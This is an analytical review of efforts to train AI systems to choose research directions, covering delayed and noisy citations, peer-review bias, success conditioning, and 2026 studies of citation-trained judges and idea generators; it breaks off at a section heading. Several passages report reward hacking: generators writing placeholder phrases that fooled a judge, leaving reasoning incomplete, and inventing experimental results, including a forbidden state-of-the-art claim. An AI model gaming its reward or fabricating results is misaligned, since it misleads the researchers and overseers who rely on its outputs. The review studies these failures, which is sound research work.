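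Waiting time is harder to reduce. A model can make many attempts in parallel, but each round of training has to wait for the results of the previous one. Over 1,000 rounds, a one-minute wait per round adds up to about 17 hours, and a one-day wait adds up to nearly three years. A game of fast self-play or a numerical answer takes seconds or minutes to score, and even the Navier–Stokes proof took less than a day to formalize and verify.

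These checks also don't assess the choice or wording of the question. The committee on Yang–Mills theory found that the difficult part of its review was deciding whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced, which Lean can't check. In the Navier–Stokes project, people started the search after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. When the agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, people again decided what to do next, judging Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moving agents to it from the other problems. OpenAI could check the proof within a day, but it hasn't described any training in which a model learned from results how to choose problems.

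## Why the results of research choices are few, late and noisy

A research direction is a problem or approach that a scientist chooses to work on before any results exist. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of quick games, each with a clear winner. A scientist may choose only a few dozen directions in a career, wait years to learn how each one turned out, and never find out whether another choice would have gone better. The usual measure of the outcome is citations, the number of later papers that refer to the work.

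### Years of waiting

Most citations come years after a paper is published. According to *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018), physics papers receive 16 percent of their 30-year citations in the first two years, and psychology papers 7 percent. Papers take nine years to reach half of their 30-year total in physics, 13 in psychology and 14 in social science.

A ranking of papers by citations can settle sooner than their citation totals do. *Groups of Highly Cited Publications* (2013) compared lists of the most cited papers as the counting period grew a year at a time. It took three to four years in physics, and five or more in mathematics, before at least 80 percent of the papers on one list were also on the next.

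Some papers go almost unnoticed for much longer. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) measured delayed recognition in tens of millions of papers and found no natural boundary between ordinary papers and extreme cases. The most extreme cases tended to become important in a different field from the one they were published in. Existing models of how citations accumulate could not predict such delays.

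### Few successes to learn from

Citations are also very unequal. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) examined ten computer science conferences and found that the ten most cited papers at each, roughly a fifth of the papers, received 47 percent of the citations on average. The less cited half received 9 to 17 percent.

When a few papers account for so many of the citations, researchers can learn little from a small sample about which directions are good. A group that completes 20 projects, each with a 4 percent chance of becoming highly cited, has a 44 percent chance of having none succeed. It couldn't tell from its own record whether those projects were better than projects with a 1 percent chance.

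### Noise and prestige

Peer review is faster than citations at judging a paper, but not very consistent. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports that each committee would have accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with a quarter if acceptance were random. The committees' quality scores had a correlation of 0.546.

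Among accepted papers, the correlation between the scores and later citations was only 0.051. That may understate what reviewers know, since accepted papers all scored fairly well and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the conference's organisers also traced 680 rejected papers and found that their scores did correlate with later citations. Reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the most influential ones. For accepted NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023, *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) gives correlations between 0.085 and 0.103, so review scores account for about 1 percent of the variation in citation rates.

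Reputation affects these verdicts too. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague to 3,300 potential reviewers. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 22.6 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48.2 percent of those who saw no name and 65.4 percent of those who saw the colleague's name. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) reports that a 2017 experiment at the computer science conference WSDM also found that reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions.

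It is unclear whether visibility on social media increases a paper's citations. *Position* (2024) cites early evidence that papers shared there later received more citations, but also randomised trials that found no significant effect.

Prestige can make a research direction look better than it is. Suppose topics A and B are equally promising. Famous groups write a fifth of all papers, and 80 percent of their papers are on A, compared with 20 percent of everyone else's. On either topic, 4 percent of the famous groups' papers become highly cited, compared with 1 percent of everyone else's. Topic A then makes up 32 percent of all papers but 50 percent of the highly cited ones. A model that imitated the highly cited papers would choose A more often than researchers do overall, even though the topic had no effect on whether a paper became highly cited.

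Recording who wrote each paper would fix the problem in this example, but real records leave out much of what distinguishes research groups, such as their funding, equipment and students' skill.

### The direction nobody took

The ChessBench dataset has an estimated value for every legal move in each position, but the record of a research project has a result only for the direction the group took. A paper with 50 citations may have been the best or the worst of five projects the group considered.

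Comparing groups that chose differently helps show the effect of the choice only if the groups were otherwise alike. The published record omits many projects that failed, so a direction that ten groups tried and one completed can look like a success. An accurate record of one attempt can't show how much of the result was luck, because the same group can't start again from the same point.

### Conditioning on high citation

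Success conditioning, which imitates only the choices that led to success, can still help under these conditions. As an invented example, let 90 percent of a field's projects be incremental, with a 1 percent chance of becoming highly cited, and 10 percent be ambitious, with a 4 percent chance. Of 1,000 projects, nine incremental and four ambitious ones become highly cited. A model that imitates those 13 chooses ambitious projects 4/13 = 31 percent of the time. Its success rate is

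0.69 × 1% + 0.31 × 4% = 1.9%,

up from 1.3 percent. This is a relative gain of 48 percent, though about 98 of every 100 projects still fail to become highly cited.

The process can be repeated with results from projects chosen in the new proportions. Each round multiplies the ratio of ambitious to incremental projects by four, because ambitious projects are four times as likely to succeed.

| Rounds | Ambitious projects | Success rate |
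|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 31% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 64% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 88% | 3.6% |

With a five-year wait for citations in each round, the third round would end after 15 years. The success rates might have changed by then, for instance because more researchers were working on the ambitious topics.

A developer could avoid the wait by applying the first round's estimates again, but this would repeat any errors in them. Of 100 ambitious projects, four should succeed on average, but by chance at most one succeeds about 9 percent of the time, and seven or more succeed about 11 percent of the time. If only one succeeds, alongside nine of the 900 incremental projects, the two kinds look equally good and the ambitious share stays at 10 percent, however often the developer reuses the data. If seven succeed instead, the share rises to 44 percent after one round and 84 percent after two. Overestimating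 ambitious projects does no harm here because they really are better, but chance could also make a worse direction look better.

Research directions that almost nobody takes gain little share from success conditioning. If one project in 10,000 follows an approach that succeeds half the time, a round of success conditioning raises that approach's share from 0.01 percent to about 0.4 percent. A record of 1,000 projects would probably not include the approach at all. Russo proves more generally that, for a fixed amount of change in the policy (by the measure that success conditioning uses), the largest share a rare choice can reach grows with the square root of its original share. So a choice that is 100 times rarer can reach only about a tenth of the share.

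### Voting, pooling, labels and personas

Voting lowers the success rate in this example because it returns the most common choice. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the ambitious share from 10 to 1.2 percent and the success rate from 1.3 to 1.04 percent. Unlike the weak chess players' scattered mistakes, researchers' choices may cluster around whatever is safe or fashionable, and a vote would reinforce that.

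Pooling looks more useful, at least for the knowledge that goes into a choice. A model can find a connection between fields, as OpenAI's model did with the Erdős conjecture. But pooling good judgment would require the people who choose directions well to write more about those directions than others do, and how much someone publishes also depends on their funding, speed and group size.

Labels based on citations measure the results of research choices directly, but recent papers have hardly any citations yet. A model trained on these labels would mostly learn which research directions succeeded several years ago. The labels also reflect luck and prestige.

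Persona prompts have the same problem with prestige, because a scientist's reputation partly reflects advantages like the one the finance manuscript got from the laureate's name. The published record also contains little about the directions a scientist turned down, as in Einstein's case.

### How current models choose

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested whether models choose the same next steps as researchers do. It used 19 machine-learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026. A model saw each paper's goal and main results, along with two possible next directions, one from that paper's suggestions for future work and one from a similar paper. For a project on agents that search biomedical papers, the original suggestion was to give the agents more tools, such as one for following citations, and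 the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

Each model saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders. It counted as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their direction both times, which random choices would do 25 percent of the time. The eight models, all from 2025, agreed in between 45 percent (Llama 4 Maverick) and 67.5 percent (Gemini 3 Pro) of cases.

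In a pilot study, ten people judged 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction 61 percent of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so random choices would have scored 50 percent. The models' results are roughly comparable if half of the cases where a model's answer changed with the order count as agreement, since the model picked the authors' direction in one of the two orders. By that measure the models agreed with the authors 55 to 76 percent of the time. People and models therefore seem to perform similarly, though the people saw fewer pairs and most had no degree above a bachelor's.

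Agreement with the authors does not necessarily show good judgment, because the alternative was a real suggestion from another paper and may have been the better direction. A program that picked the option whose wording was closer to the project description would have agreed with the authors on 80 percent of the pairs, more than any model did.

The disagreements were also systematic. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models chose the alternative in both orders. Trehan and Chopra noticed a recurring preference for testing a method at larger scale or in new settings over improving or applying it. For the cases in which a model had consistently chosen the alternative, they also asked most of the models to predict what the authors would choose. The models kept their original answer in 73 percent of these cases and switched consistently to the authors' direction in only 7 percent. The test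 doesn't show whether the models share a bias or sometimes choose a better next step than the authors did.

Choosing between two written options is easier than coming up with one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature published by the end of 2025. They compared the proposals with papers from those areas published in 2026. They measured how much the proposals and papers overlapped in the earlier work they cited, and whether they shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan, with more credit for the rarer kinds of match.

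The researchers set a human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. The models reached about 26 percent of that level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. They often chose the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't bring them up to the human level. Several of the models were small and cheap, such as Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models might do better.

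Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas no human paper shared received the lowest ratings. This counts against the idea that such proposals are opportunities everyone missed, although the experts were also predicting what would work, and nobody carried out the proposals.

### Using earlier signals

Researchers can shorten the wait by using a proxy, an early signal that stands in for the eventual result. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes an analysis of Italian publications which found that two or three years of citations were enough for robust indicators in every field except mathematics. This can be true even if most citations arrive later, as long as the papers with more early citations usually stay ahead.

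Early citations are the least reliable proxy for the papers that matter most here. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) found that citations in the first two years underestimate the impact of papers that go on to receive at least 400 over 30 years. *Is scientific literature subject to a sell-by-date?* (2009) followed papers from 1981 and grouped them by when their citations arrived. After three years, the "flash in the pan" papers had the highest citation scores, and the delayed papers had the lowest, below their field's average. After 20 years the order had reversed, and most delayed papers scored more than twice their field's average.

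Suppose, in the earlier example, half of the successful ambitious projects take more than two years to be recognised, while the successful incremental ones are recognised at once. After two years, the ambitious projects appear to have a success rate of 2 percent instead of 4, and success conditioning raises their share to 18 percent instead of 31. If three quarters of their successes come late, the two kinds of project appear equally likely to succeed, and the share doesn't rise at all. If even more come late, the model would learn to avoid ambitious work.

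Another possible proxy is a model trained to predict citations or expert ratings. It can score an idea immediately and may average out some of the noise in the results it learned from, but it would not average out a consistent bias, for example toward prestige.

### Training on the past and grading on what came next

A developer can avoid the wait for results by giving a model only the literature up to some date, asking it for research directions, and grading them by what happened afterwards. With a cutoff in 2000, for example, 25 years of results would be available at once.

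Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, tried a short version of this. A language model proposed 200 ideas on ten machine-learning topics, half of them after reading papers from before June 2023 and half with only the name of the topic. Jiang searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches to each idea. A matching paper's score was

0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference.

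An idea received the score of its best match, or zero if nothing matched.

The ideas based on earlier papers scored 0.297 on average and the others 0.119, but a second language model, used as a judge, rated the two groups almost equally. Among the ideas based on papers, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new.

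The scoring may explain part of that result, since an unusual idea is less likely to resemble a published paper. Jiang acknowledges that the scoring is biased towards conformity and that an idea nobody pursued scores zero, however good it was. The scores also reflect citations less than the formula suggests. The median idea based on earlier papers scored 0.403, just above the 0.4 that a paper at a leading conference gets with no citations.

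Another problem is that the model that proposed the ideas had learned from text up to December 2023, six months after the cutoff, so it could already have seen some of the papers used to grade it. Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin, but it would be one only if the model's training text had ended before the cutoff.

Training a model from scratch on old text is the more thorough solution. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They filtered out library stamps, editors' notes and modern web addresses, which can introduce later knowledge. To teach the model to follow instructions, they used answers made almost entirely of words from the historical sources, since answers written by a modern model would bring in modern ideas. Such precautions seem necessary,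 because Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model, supposedly limited to text from before 1931, correctly identified who was the American president in 1936.

The model trained on old text is much weaker. It answered 43.3 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4 percent for a smaller modern model. Part of the gap may come from questions that assume modern knowledge, but the old text is also limited, with its collection of scientific papers making up only 0.13 percent of the tokens.

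Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis.

The 1911 cutoff is rather late for a test of choosing research directions. Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which became a foundation of general relativity, so the training text could contain the direction as well as the problem. Much of the relevant physics was also in German, which an English collection like Luo and colleagues' would miss. And anyone who sets this test knows that the problem has a solution, which no one could have known in 1911.

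An opinion article, *The Einstein Test*, proposes a more general procedure. Developers would submit their system's design and training methods without knowing which historical breakthrough an expert committee would then choose for the test. This would make it harder to tailor a system to one famous answer. Repeating the test with many breakthroughs would give more results, but would still leave out promising directions that failed.

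There are no historical results for research directions that nobody took, but developers could get such results in a simulated world. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds with hidden laws and testing whether they can work out simple theories of them. A developer could run any experiment the system chose, and then run the alternatives from the same starting point. It is unknown whether judgment learned in such a world would carry over to real research.

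## Training idea generators on citation counts and researchers' ratings

Citations take years to accumulate, but a reward model can score a research idea without them. In 2026, three teams trained reward models on past citations or researchers' ratings, then used those models to train idea generators. All three report that the training improved the generators' ideas. In nearly all of their tests, however, the teams used language models to judge which ideas were better and did not carry the ideas out.

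### A judge that predicts citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) began with Scientific Judge, a model that predicts which of two papers has more citations. They took 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv through the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that neither a paper's age nor the size of its field could decide the comparison. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30 percent of its own total. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them in physics.

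The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. Training uses GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek applied to mathematics, and the citation record determines which pick is correct.

A prediction counted as correct only if the judge chose the more cited paper regardless of which paper was shown first. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 1,000 pairs from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 58.1 to 77.3 percent. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training data ended, the two judges were right 83.1 and 80.9 percent of the time. They did almost as well on papers published after the underlying models were released, so memorization of which papers had become famous can't alone explain their accuracy.

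The judge's input omits authors' names, but a paper's topic might still hint at a famous group. Tong and colleagues therefore tested the judge on 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs with very similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. It also raised the larger judge's accuracy at predicting which conference submissions reviewers had rated highly, from 76.8 to 88.5 percent, although that test used only submissions with very high or very low ratings. On biology papers from a different preprint server, its accuracy rose less, from 65.0 to 70.6 percent.

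The main test was easier than many choices a researcher faces, because the more cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 also did well without special training, scoring 81.6 percent, about one percentage point below the best trained judge.

### From judging papers to proposing ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge as the reward model for an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. During training it writes eight follow-ups to each paper, and the judge compares every pair of them, which takes 28 comparisons. An idea's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats:

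r = wins / 7.

An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons earns a reward of 0.71. GRPO then makes ideas with above-average rewards more probable. Comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one alone, but the reward is only relative, so the best of eight poor ideas can still earn the full reward.

The researchers tested the trained 30-billion-parameter generator against its starting model by giving both the same 200 papers. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which model's idea would get more citations. The trained generator won 81.5 percent of the comparisons.

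Most of this improvement didn't depend on the citation data. As a control, the team trained another generator the same way, but with rewards from the version of the 4-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained on citation data.

| Source of the reward | Wins on papers from the training months | Wins on later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Same model after citation training | 81.5% | 83.0% |

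A generator that hadn't improved would win half of its comparisons. On papers from the training months, the citation-trained judge raised the win rate 31.5 points above that level, and the control raised it 23 points. The citation data therefore added 8.5 points, or 27 percent of the total gain. On later papers, it added 12.5 points, or 38 percent. These shares are rough, because with 200 comparisons per result, a difference of 8.5 points is only about twice its standard error. Tong and colleagues also don't report a direct comparison of the two trained generators.

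The part of the gain that the control reproduced may be a real improvement, since a model can recognize good research to some extent without citation training. But the generator may also have learned to produce text that language models favor. The reward and the final vote used the same prompt, an instruction to pick the paper with the higher citation count. Any preference that the small reward model shares with the three voting models would raise the generator's score, whether or not that preference is related to quality.

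Tong and colleagues defend the vote by pointing out that the three models together identify the more cited of two real papers 84.4 percent of the time. But the abstract of a real paper reports results that somebody obtained, while a generator can make results up. In one of their examples, the starting model and the trained generator each proposed a follow-up to *The Invisible Leash*, which studies how reinforcement learning can make a model lose some of its correct solutions. The starting model proposed making a model's answers more varied before reinforcement learning. The trained generator proposed a bonus for less likely solutions, guided by the model's uncertainty. Both abstracts describe successful experiments that nobody had run. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained generator's idea, partly because it was "better-branded".

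The prompt specified an abstract like a typical paper's, so the invented results aren't surprising. The reward may also encourage them, because real papers with strong results probably get more citations, and a judge trained on real papers will tend to give higher scores to abstracts that claim such results.

### Imitating published ideas, then going further

Kale and colleagues object that a judge trained on pairs of abstracts may respond to popular topics and to the way authors phrase their results. They instructed a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers and to leave out the results. They then gave each paper one of five labels based on its citations per year, ranging from less than about one citation every three years to 40 or more a year. They trained a reward model on half of the papers and a generator on the other half,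 so that the reward model couldn't score ideas from memory.

The reward model predicted the right level for 48.0 percent of new papers, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5 and about 20 percent for guessing. Some of this accuracy probably comes from the topic, since a simple model based on word frequencies reached 34.5 percent using the goal alone and 36.2 percent using both the goal and the idea.

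The user gives the generator its goal, and GRPO compares four ideas for that goal, so any bonus for a popular topic cancels out. The reward model helps only if it can rank different ideas for the same goal. The 48.0 percent doesn't measure that, because each paper in the test supplied a single idea for its own goal.

The generator started as Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. It was trained first to imitate about 35,000 published ideas, and then by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Three evaluator models, which were also given the published ideas' citation levels, compared its ideas with the published ideas for 7,472 goals. They judged whether each new idea's expected contribution was at least comparable to the published one's, with instructions to answer no in borderline cases. The table shows how often they answered yes.

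| Evaluator | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

Two of the three evaluators rated the ideas higher after imitation, although the majority vote seems to show imitation pulling the generator down towards the average of its sources. The majority vote followed GPT-4o, which often had the deciding vote because GPT-4.1 accepted more than half of the ideas and GPT-5.1 accepted almost none. The average of the three evaluators' acceptance rates rose from 29.6 percent for the starting model to 30.5 percent after imitation. With thousands of goals, chance can't explain the evaluators' disagreement about whether imitation helped.

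Even a clear drop would have been hard to interpret. Kale and colleagues balanced the training examples across citation levels, so 17 percent came from the highest level, which very few papers reach. The generator therefore learned to copy an average well above that of the literature. A drop could also have come from a small model's copying errors or a change in writing style. The team reports no comparison with a generator that imitated only the most cited ideas (a form of success conditioning), which would test the averaging argument more directly.

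The results for reinforcement learning are more consistent, since all three evaluators strongly preferred the ideas the generator produced after this training. It is less clear whether those ideas are as good as published ones. If the evaluators accepted every tie, they should accept a perfect imitator's ideas at least half the time. After reinforcement learning, a majority of the evaluators accepted just over half of the generator's ideas, but GPT-5.1 accepted only a fifth. The instruction to reject borderline cases lowers all of these rates by an unknown amount.

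Kale and colleagues observe that the ideas became more concrete after reinforcement learning, with clearer components and engineering detail. The added detail could make an idea better or only make it look more like a highly cited paper. One sample idea, for a system that detects fake faces, includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, even though the prompt had forbidden such claims and nobody had built the system.

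### Learning one researcher's taste

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate generator for each of five "researchers", to match that researcher's preferences. Two are people, called PhD 1 and PhD 2, and three are language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). All five rated the same 2,000 AI-generated ideas, which answered 400 real requests for research ideas. The people rated how much they liked each idea on a five-point scale, while the models gave separate scores for qualities such as novelty and feasibility.

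The team then trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings and tested it on 80 new requests. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two ideas a person had rated higher.

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Correct for PhD 1 | Correct for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other person | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
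| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The two people had similar tastes, and the language models' ratings were a poor substitute for either person's. The reward model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted PhD 2's preferences less accurately than chance. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the reward models trained on language models' ratings also had a literature review as input. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt the other two teams' results, which rely entirely on language models' votes.

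Gu and colleagues took more precautions against exploitation. For each request, the generator writes eight ideas. A separate model rewrites each one in neutral language, without promotional wording or unsupported certainty, and the reward model scores the rewritten version. Another model, the quality judge, reads the original and scores it from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each score s becomes a penalty of (4 − s)/4. The reward is

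R = taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty.

Suppose an idea has a taste score of 4.5 and quality scores of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 4. The quality penalties add up to 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, so the reward is 3.5. If the text is 3,000 characters long, 1,000 over the limit, the reward drops by another point to 2.5.

The team compared each trained generator, which has 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4.1, a much older model than the ones that served as researchers. On 76 new requests, the three language models chose their own generators' ideas over GPT-4.1's 57 to 68 percent of the time. Without knowing which model had written which idea, PhD 1 preferred their own generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30. The two PhDs' comparisons are the only human evaluations of the trained generators' ideas in the three projects. They are too small to settle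 much, since random choices would favor the generator in at least 19 of 30 pairs about 10 percent of the time, and in at least 17 about 29 percent of the time.

The human tests also can't show whether learning personal taste helped. Gu and colleagues checked this with the language models, which preferred ideas from the generator trained for them to ideas from one trained for another model in 63 to 97 percent of comparisons. They don't report the same comparison for the two people, who may have liked the ideas because of the general quality checks.

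Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that those checks mattered a great deal. With Terra as the judge, the full system beat a version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons. It beat a version without the taste reward in 51 and one without neutral rewriting in 45, though the last result could be due to chance. The version without the quality judge, which was trained on the learned taste score with only format and length limits, therefore seems to have worked worst.

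### How generators exploit a judge

A reward model is an approximation, and a generator that trains against it for long enough tends to exploit its errors. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a judge model checked whether a generated idea matched the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to write incomplete placeholder phrases instead of an idea. The judge filled in the gaps from the abstract, rated the result a very good match, and gave the full reward. The researchers revised the judge's instructions, had several models deliberate, and checked the judge against 177 examples that experts had labelled.

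That trick is obvious to anyone who reads the output, but a generator that learns to sound important would be harder to catch. Jiang compared 200 AI-generated ideas with papers published afterwards and had a language model rate each idea's expected impact from 1 to 10. Ideas that a model wrote from only the name of a topic averaged 8.17, while ideas that it wrote after reading earlier papers averaged 7.87. Yet only 42 percent of the ideas written from a topic name closely matched a later paper, compared with 81 percent of those based on earlier papers. Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those rated higher for expected impact tended to score slightly lower for later impact (correlation −0.22).

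Jiang describes many of the overrated ideas as grand but vague. A game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several AI agents got 8.0 out of 10 for overall quality but matched no later paper. A narrower idea about making image generators more efficient got 7.33 and matched a later paper that received 53 citations. Some of the vague ideas may have been good ones that nobody pursued. Even so, Jiang warns against using these ratings as a training reward, because a generator could raise its score by proposing vaguer and more ambitious ideas.

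The judge in that study was not trained on citations, much like the control in Tong and colleagues' experiment. Such training might correct some of the judge's errors. None of the three teams tested this by comparing their generated ideas with later papers, although Tong and colleagues used 2025 papers as starting points, many of which must now have real follow-ups.

### What experts and experiments add

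Human experts are less easily impressed by good presentation. In the blind expert review by Zhong and colleagues, AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. A reward that depends on presentation would therefore train models to improve at what they already do best.

Expert ratings can also be wrong about how well an idea will work when somebody tries it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) discusses two studies of this by Si and colleagues. In the first, more than 100 researchers in language processing wrote and reviewed ideas, and the reviewers rated the AI-generated ideas as more novel than the human ones. In the second, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and the ratings of the AI ideas fell further than those of the human ideas. They changed about three experimental details in each project but didn't alter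 the proposed algorithms, so the drop seems to reflect weaknesses in the ideas rather than in how people carried them out.

A reward model can learn from published experimental results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a paper had compared on the same benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method had performed better, and let it search earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77 percent of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and the other leading models of the time did no better than chance.

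They also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' project that researchers had already carried out. It correctly predicted which of two ideas was better 63.6 percent of the time. Some of the ideas were AI-generated, so this test is closer to what a reward model would have to do, though the sample is small.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used public leaderboards to build a similar set of 11,488 pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them was right 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. When the researchers tried to train a model to reason about the pairs by reinforcement learning alone, it exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so they had to train it to imitate examples of reasoning first.

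General-purpose models seem much better at predicting citations than at predicting which method will work. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on Tong and colleagues' citation pairs under the stricter rule, which required the right answer in both orders. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and tests differ. But popularity may be easier to infer from an abstract than success. If so, a judge trained on citations may mostly be learning about popularity.

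### Whether a judge can exceed its community

A model that learns from a community's verdicts can become more accurate than the community's individual members. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict from a short research pitch which of four tiers of journal had published the work. They chose journal tiers over citations because citations take time to accumulate and prestige influences them.

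One test compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members on 120 management research pitches. The best trained model chose the right tier 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.6 percent for the experts' majority vote, an average of 31.1 percent for leading models without this training, and 25 percent for guessing. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the experts agreed with one another barely more often than by chance. The model had learned from thousands of past decisions, so it could average out much more of this noise.

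But the right answer in this test is whatever tier of journal published the work. If good work often ends up in a low-tier journal, a judge that recognises it loses points. To see what averaging can and can't fix, suppose that a reviewer's verdict on an idea is

v = q + b + e,

where q is the idea's quality, b is a bias that the whole field shares, such as a preference for fashionable topics, and e is the reviewer's individual error. Assume that the three are independent, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 2. One reviewer's verdict then has a correlation of 1/√3.25 = 0.55 with quality. A judge that learns the field's average verdict perfectly removes e and reaches 1/√1.25 = 0.89. More verdicts from the same field can't raise it further, because every one of them contains b.

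Training a generator against this judge can make the bias much more harmful. Among published papers, one extra point from the judge means 1/1.25 = 0.8 extra points of quality on average. But making an idea fashionable may be easier for a generator than making it good. If the variance of b among the generator's ideas is 4 instead of 0.25, one extra point from the same judge means only 1/5 = 0.2 extra points of quality on average.

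A judge trained on experimental results isn't limited in the same way, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Wen and colleagues asked groups of five experts to predict which idea in a pair would do better on benchmarks, using 45 pairs from the experts' own specialties. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have given 27. This is some evidence that a judge can exceed its community, but 45 pairs is a small sample, and benchmark performance is a narrow measure of an idea's quality.

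A judge can improve a generator only if it recognises good ideas more reliably than the generator produces them. Suppose 5 percent of a generator's ideas are good, and a judge accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. Good ideas then make up 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19) = 17 percent of the accepted ideas, more than three times their original share. Reinforcement learning can train the generator to produce more ideas like the accepted ones.

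Checking an answer in mathematics is often much easier than finding it, but good research ideas seem hard to recognise as well as to find, given that Wen and colleagues' experts did no better than chance. A result from Gu and colleagues also shows that a judge can be of little help in choosing among ideas. The reward model trained on Terra's ratings correctly ordered 77 percent of the pairs in its test. But when the reward model picked the best of eight ideas from the untrained generator, Terra still preferred the trained generator's idea in 60 of 76 comparisons, the same number as when the untrained generator wrote only one idea. The eight ideas may have been too similar for the choice to matter, or the reward model may have picked ideas that it overrated.

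Also, even a perfect judge can choose only among the ideas it gets. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that ideas from language models cover a substantially narrower range than human ideas. If none of the eight ideas in a group is good, Tong and colleagues' tournament usually still has a winner, so the training would keep reinforcing the least bad idea. In mathematics, by contrast, the model learns nothing from a group of wrong answers.

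## Searching and training on the results of experiments

Running an experiment shows whether a research idea works, which a judge can only predict. In Si and colleagues' earlier studies, researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that the average effectiveness rating then fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for AI-generated ideas, but only from 4.83 to 4.78 for human ones.

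Reinforcement learning needs thousands of results, and people would take too long to run the experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automated the experiments for two machine-learning tasks.

### How the automated experiments work

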